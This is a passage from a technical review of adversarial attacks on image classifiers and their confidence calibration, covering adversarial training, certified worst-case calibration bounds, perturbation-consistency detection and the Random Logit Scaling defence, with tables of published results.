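Without an attacker, β is zero and the best prediction is the true probability. An attacker moves the best prediction towards one half. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, for example, it is 0.74. Adversarial training therefore makes a network underconfident, so an overconfidence attack has to raise its confidence by more. An underconfidence attack tries to raise the entropy, which with two classes is highest exactly on the class boundary. If the attacker can't push an image across the boundary, the entropy can't reach its maximum.

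This does not prove robustness. The derivation treats β as fixed, although β depends on the network. A prediction that starts with less confidence isn't necessarily harder to move, and an attack that can't cross the boundary may still come very close to it.

They took 23 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks that resist attacks, and measured how far an attacker could move the entropy of each prediction. On CIFAR-10, where the largest possible entropy is 2.30, the average distance between the highest and lowest entropy was 0.34 to 0.92, leaving out one network whose gradients are unreliable. On ImageNet, where the largest possible entropy is 6.91, it was 1.35 to 2.27. A network's resistance to attacks on the label only roughly indicated how well its entropy resisted attack. One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy under attack of 63.9 percent and the widest range of entropies,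 while another had an accuracy of 52.5 percent and one of the narrowest ranges.

None of the 23 was an ordinary network, so we can't tell from the ranking how much adversarial training helped. The later journal version by Ledda and colleagues includes one comparison between an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one, both of which label every pixel of a photograph. The average range was 0.25 for the adversarially trained network and 2.64 for the ordinary one, out of a possible 3.04. The two networks also had different architectures, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

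Emde and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers with the same architecture. The figures are calibration errors in percent. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 levels on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet.

| Label-preserving attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
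| None | 3.06 | 20.69 | 3.70 | 9.03 |
| Lower the true class | 18.79 | 23.51 | 47.23 | 11.62 |
| Lower the predicted class | 11.87 | 25.59 | 25.17 | 13.54 |
| Raise the predicted class | 5.19 | 11.92 | 23.72 | 0.91 |

The adversarially trained networks had more stable calibration under attack, but worse calibration to begin with. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was worse calibrated before any attack than the ordinary one was under the strongest attack. Raising the confidence of the adversarially trained ImageNet network reduced its calibration error to 0.91 percent, which suggests that it had been underconfident, as the theory predicts. Anyone who uses such a network for its resistance to attack should therefore recalibrate it. Temperature scaling can correct general underconfidence, but it will also make overconfidence attacks more effective.

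### Bounds on the worst case

A certificate replaces testing against known attacks with a bound that holds for every perturbation up to a given size. Emde and colleagues build on Gaussian smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the results. The combined results give a radius within which the predicted class stays the same, and a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the confidence. The calculation uses random samples, so the limits hold with high probability, not with certainty.

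The Brier score, a measure related to calibration, is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its worst case is simple to find. The attacker can't change which answers are right, so the worst confidence is l for a right answer and u for a wrong one:

worst Brier score = (1/N) · [ Σ_right (1 − l_n)² + Σ_wrong u_n² ]

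The worst-case ECE is harder to find because a small change can move a prediction into another bin, and errors within a bin can cancel. Emde and colleagues search for it by optimising over both the confidences and the bins, and solve this problem approximately. An exact solution would be an upper bound on the ECE under attack. Their solver may miss the maximum, so its result can be too low and isn't a guarantee, which they acknowledge by calling it approximate.

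They also fine-tuned smoothed CIFAR-10 networks on attacks that target calibration. The radius limits the overall size of the perturbation. A radius of 0.2, if spread evenly across the image, changes each pixel by slightly less than one brightness level.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst-case ECE, adversarial training | Worst-case ECE, best calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
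| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The training helped at larger radii, but the bounds there are too loose to be very useful. On ImageNet the improvement was only 1 to 2 percent. Certification also takes a lot of computation, since the experiments used 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

### When does a second look add information?

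A check that needs less computation is to alter the input slightly and see whether the prediction changes. Kalita and Singh (2026) tested this in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* with six mild changes: a two-degree rotation, more brightness, more contrast, a little noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of the share of changes that leave the label the same and the stability of the confidence.

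Their analysis starts from the margin, which is the gap between the two largest logits. Suppose a change to the image moves the logits by a vector Δ and another class j overtakes the predicted class k. Then j must have gained at least the margin on k:

margin ≤ Δ_j − Δ_k ≤ |Δ_j| + |Δ_k| ≤ √2 · |Δ|

Whether the label changes depends on the margin and Δ. The original logits already determine the margin, so the consistency score can add information only through Δ. If Δ follows the same pattern for correctly and incorrectly classified images with the same logits, the consistency score is redundant.

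On ordinary images with similar margins, the size of Δ separated right from wrong predictions barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, the consistency score detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence. It also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

An attack makes the logits themselves misleading, and a second check can help. Kalita and Singh predicted this before running the experiment, which used PGD on 14 CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the AUROC for separating attacked images from ordinary ones, for each maximum change per pixel. Embedding drift is how far the six changes move the embedding.

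| Score | 2 of 255 levels | 4 of 255 levels | 8 of 255 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Embedding drift | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

Consistency is computed from several embeddings of the same input, so the limit on scores computed from one embedding doesn't apply to it. Two images with the same embedding can have different embeddings after both are blurred.

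An adaptive attacker can include the check in the attack's objective. Kalita and Singh ran such an attack on four of the networks, maximising the cross-entropy minus λ times the instability under the six changes.

| Largest change per pixel | λ | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 255 levels | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4 of 255 levels | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
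| 4 of 255 levels | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8 of 255 levels | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8 of 255 levels | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8 of 255 levels | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

They conclude that the attacker can fool the network or stay stable, but rarely both. That is true at λ = 5, where the very low AUROC mostly reflects images that kept their label. But at λ = 1 with the larger budget, the attack still changed 86 percent of the labels while detection AUROC fell to 0.67, which favours the attacker. They tried only this objective and do not claim robustness.

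The inequality also gives a way to certify, at a chosen risk, that the six changes won't alter an image's label. One measures √2·|Δ| for each change on a set of unlabelled images, takes the largest value for each image, and certifies new images whose margin exceeds nearly all of these values. With the risk set to 5 percent, the rule certified 23 percent of images, and at most 0.3 percent of the images in any run were certified and still changed their label. The guarantee covers only these six mild changes to ordinary images. It doesn't protect against an attacker, who can enlarge the margin of a wrong class and doesn't choose images at random.

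### Hiding the scores

Dashtbani and colleagues propose Random Logit Scaling, a defence that deliberately makes the reported confidence less accurate. It multiplies the logits by a random positive number before softmax, which is equivalent to choosing a new temperature for each query. The method requires no retraining, and it doesn't change the predicted class, so classification accuracy stays the same.

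This defence targets black-box attackers who see the probabilities. Such an attacker makes a small change to the image, checks whether the probability of the correct class has fallen, and keeps the change if it has. In the toy case, a random factor between 0.5 and 2 would make the reported confidence at A vary between 0.69 and 0.995, so the attacker couldn't tell whether a change had lowered the true confidence from 0.91 to 0.90. Dashtbani and colleagues report that the defence improved robustness against Square, the black-box attack behind the calibration results above, by up to 80 percent and distorted the confidence less than other randomised defences did.

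An attacker can reduce the effect of the random factor by averaging the results of repeated queries. With three or more classes, there may also be a method that needs fewer queries. The factor multiplies all the differences between logits equally, so it cancels from a ratio such as (s_1 − s_2)/(s_1 − s_3), which anyone who sees all the probabilities can compute. As the paper acknowledges, the defence has no effect on attackers who use only the predicted label. A white-box attacker can also ignore the factor and use the original logits.

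Even where the defence works, it scrambles the confidence for the user as well as the attacker. A doctor who submits the same scan twice could get 0.69 and then 0.995 instead of the original 0.91, and neither number would better indicate whether the diagnosis is right.
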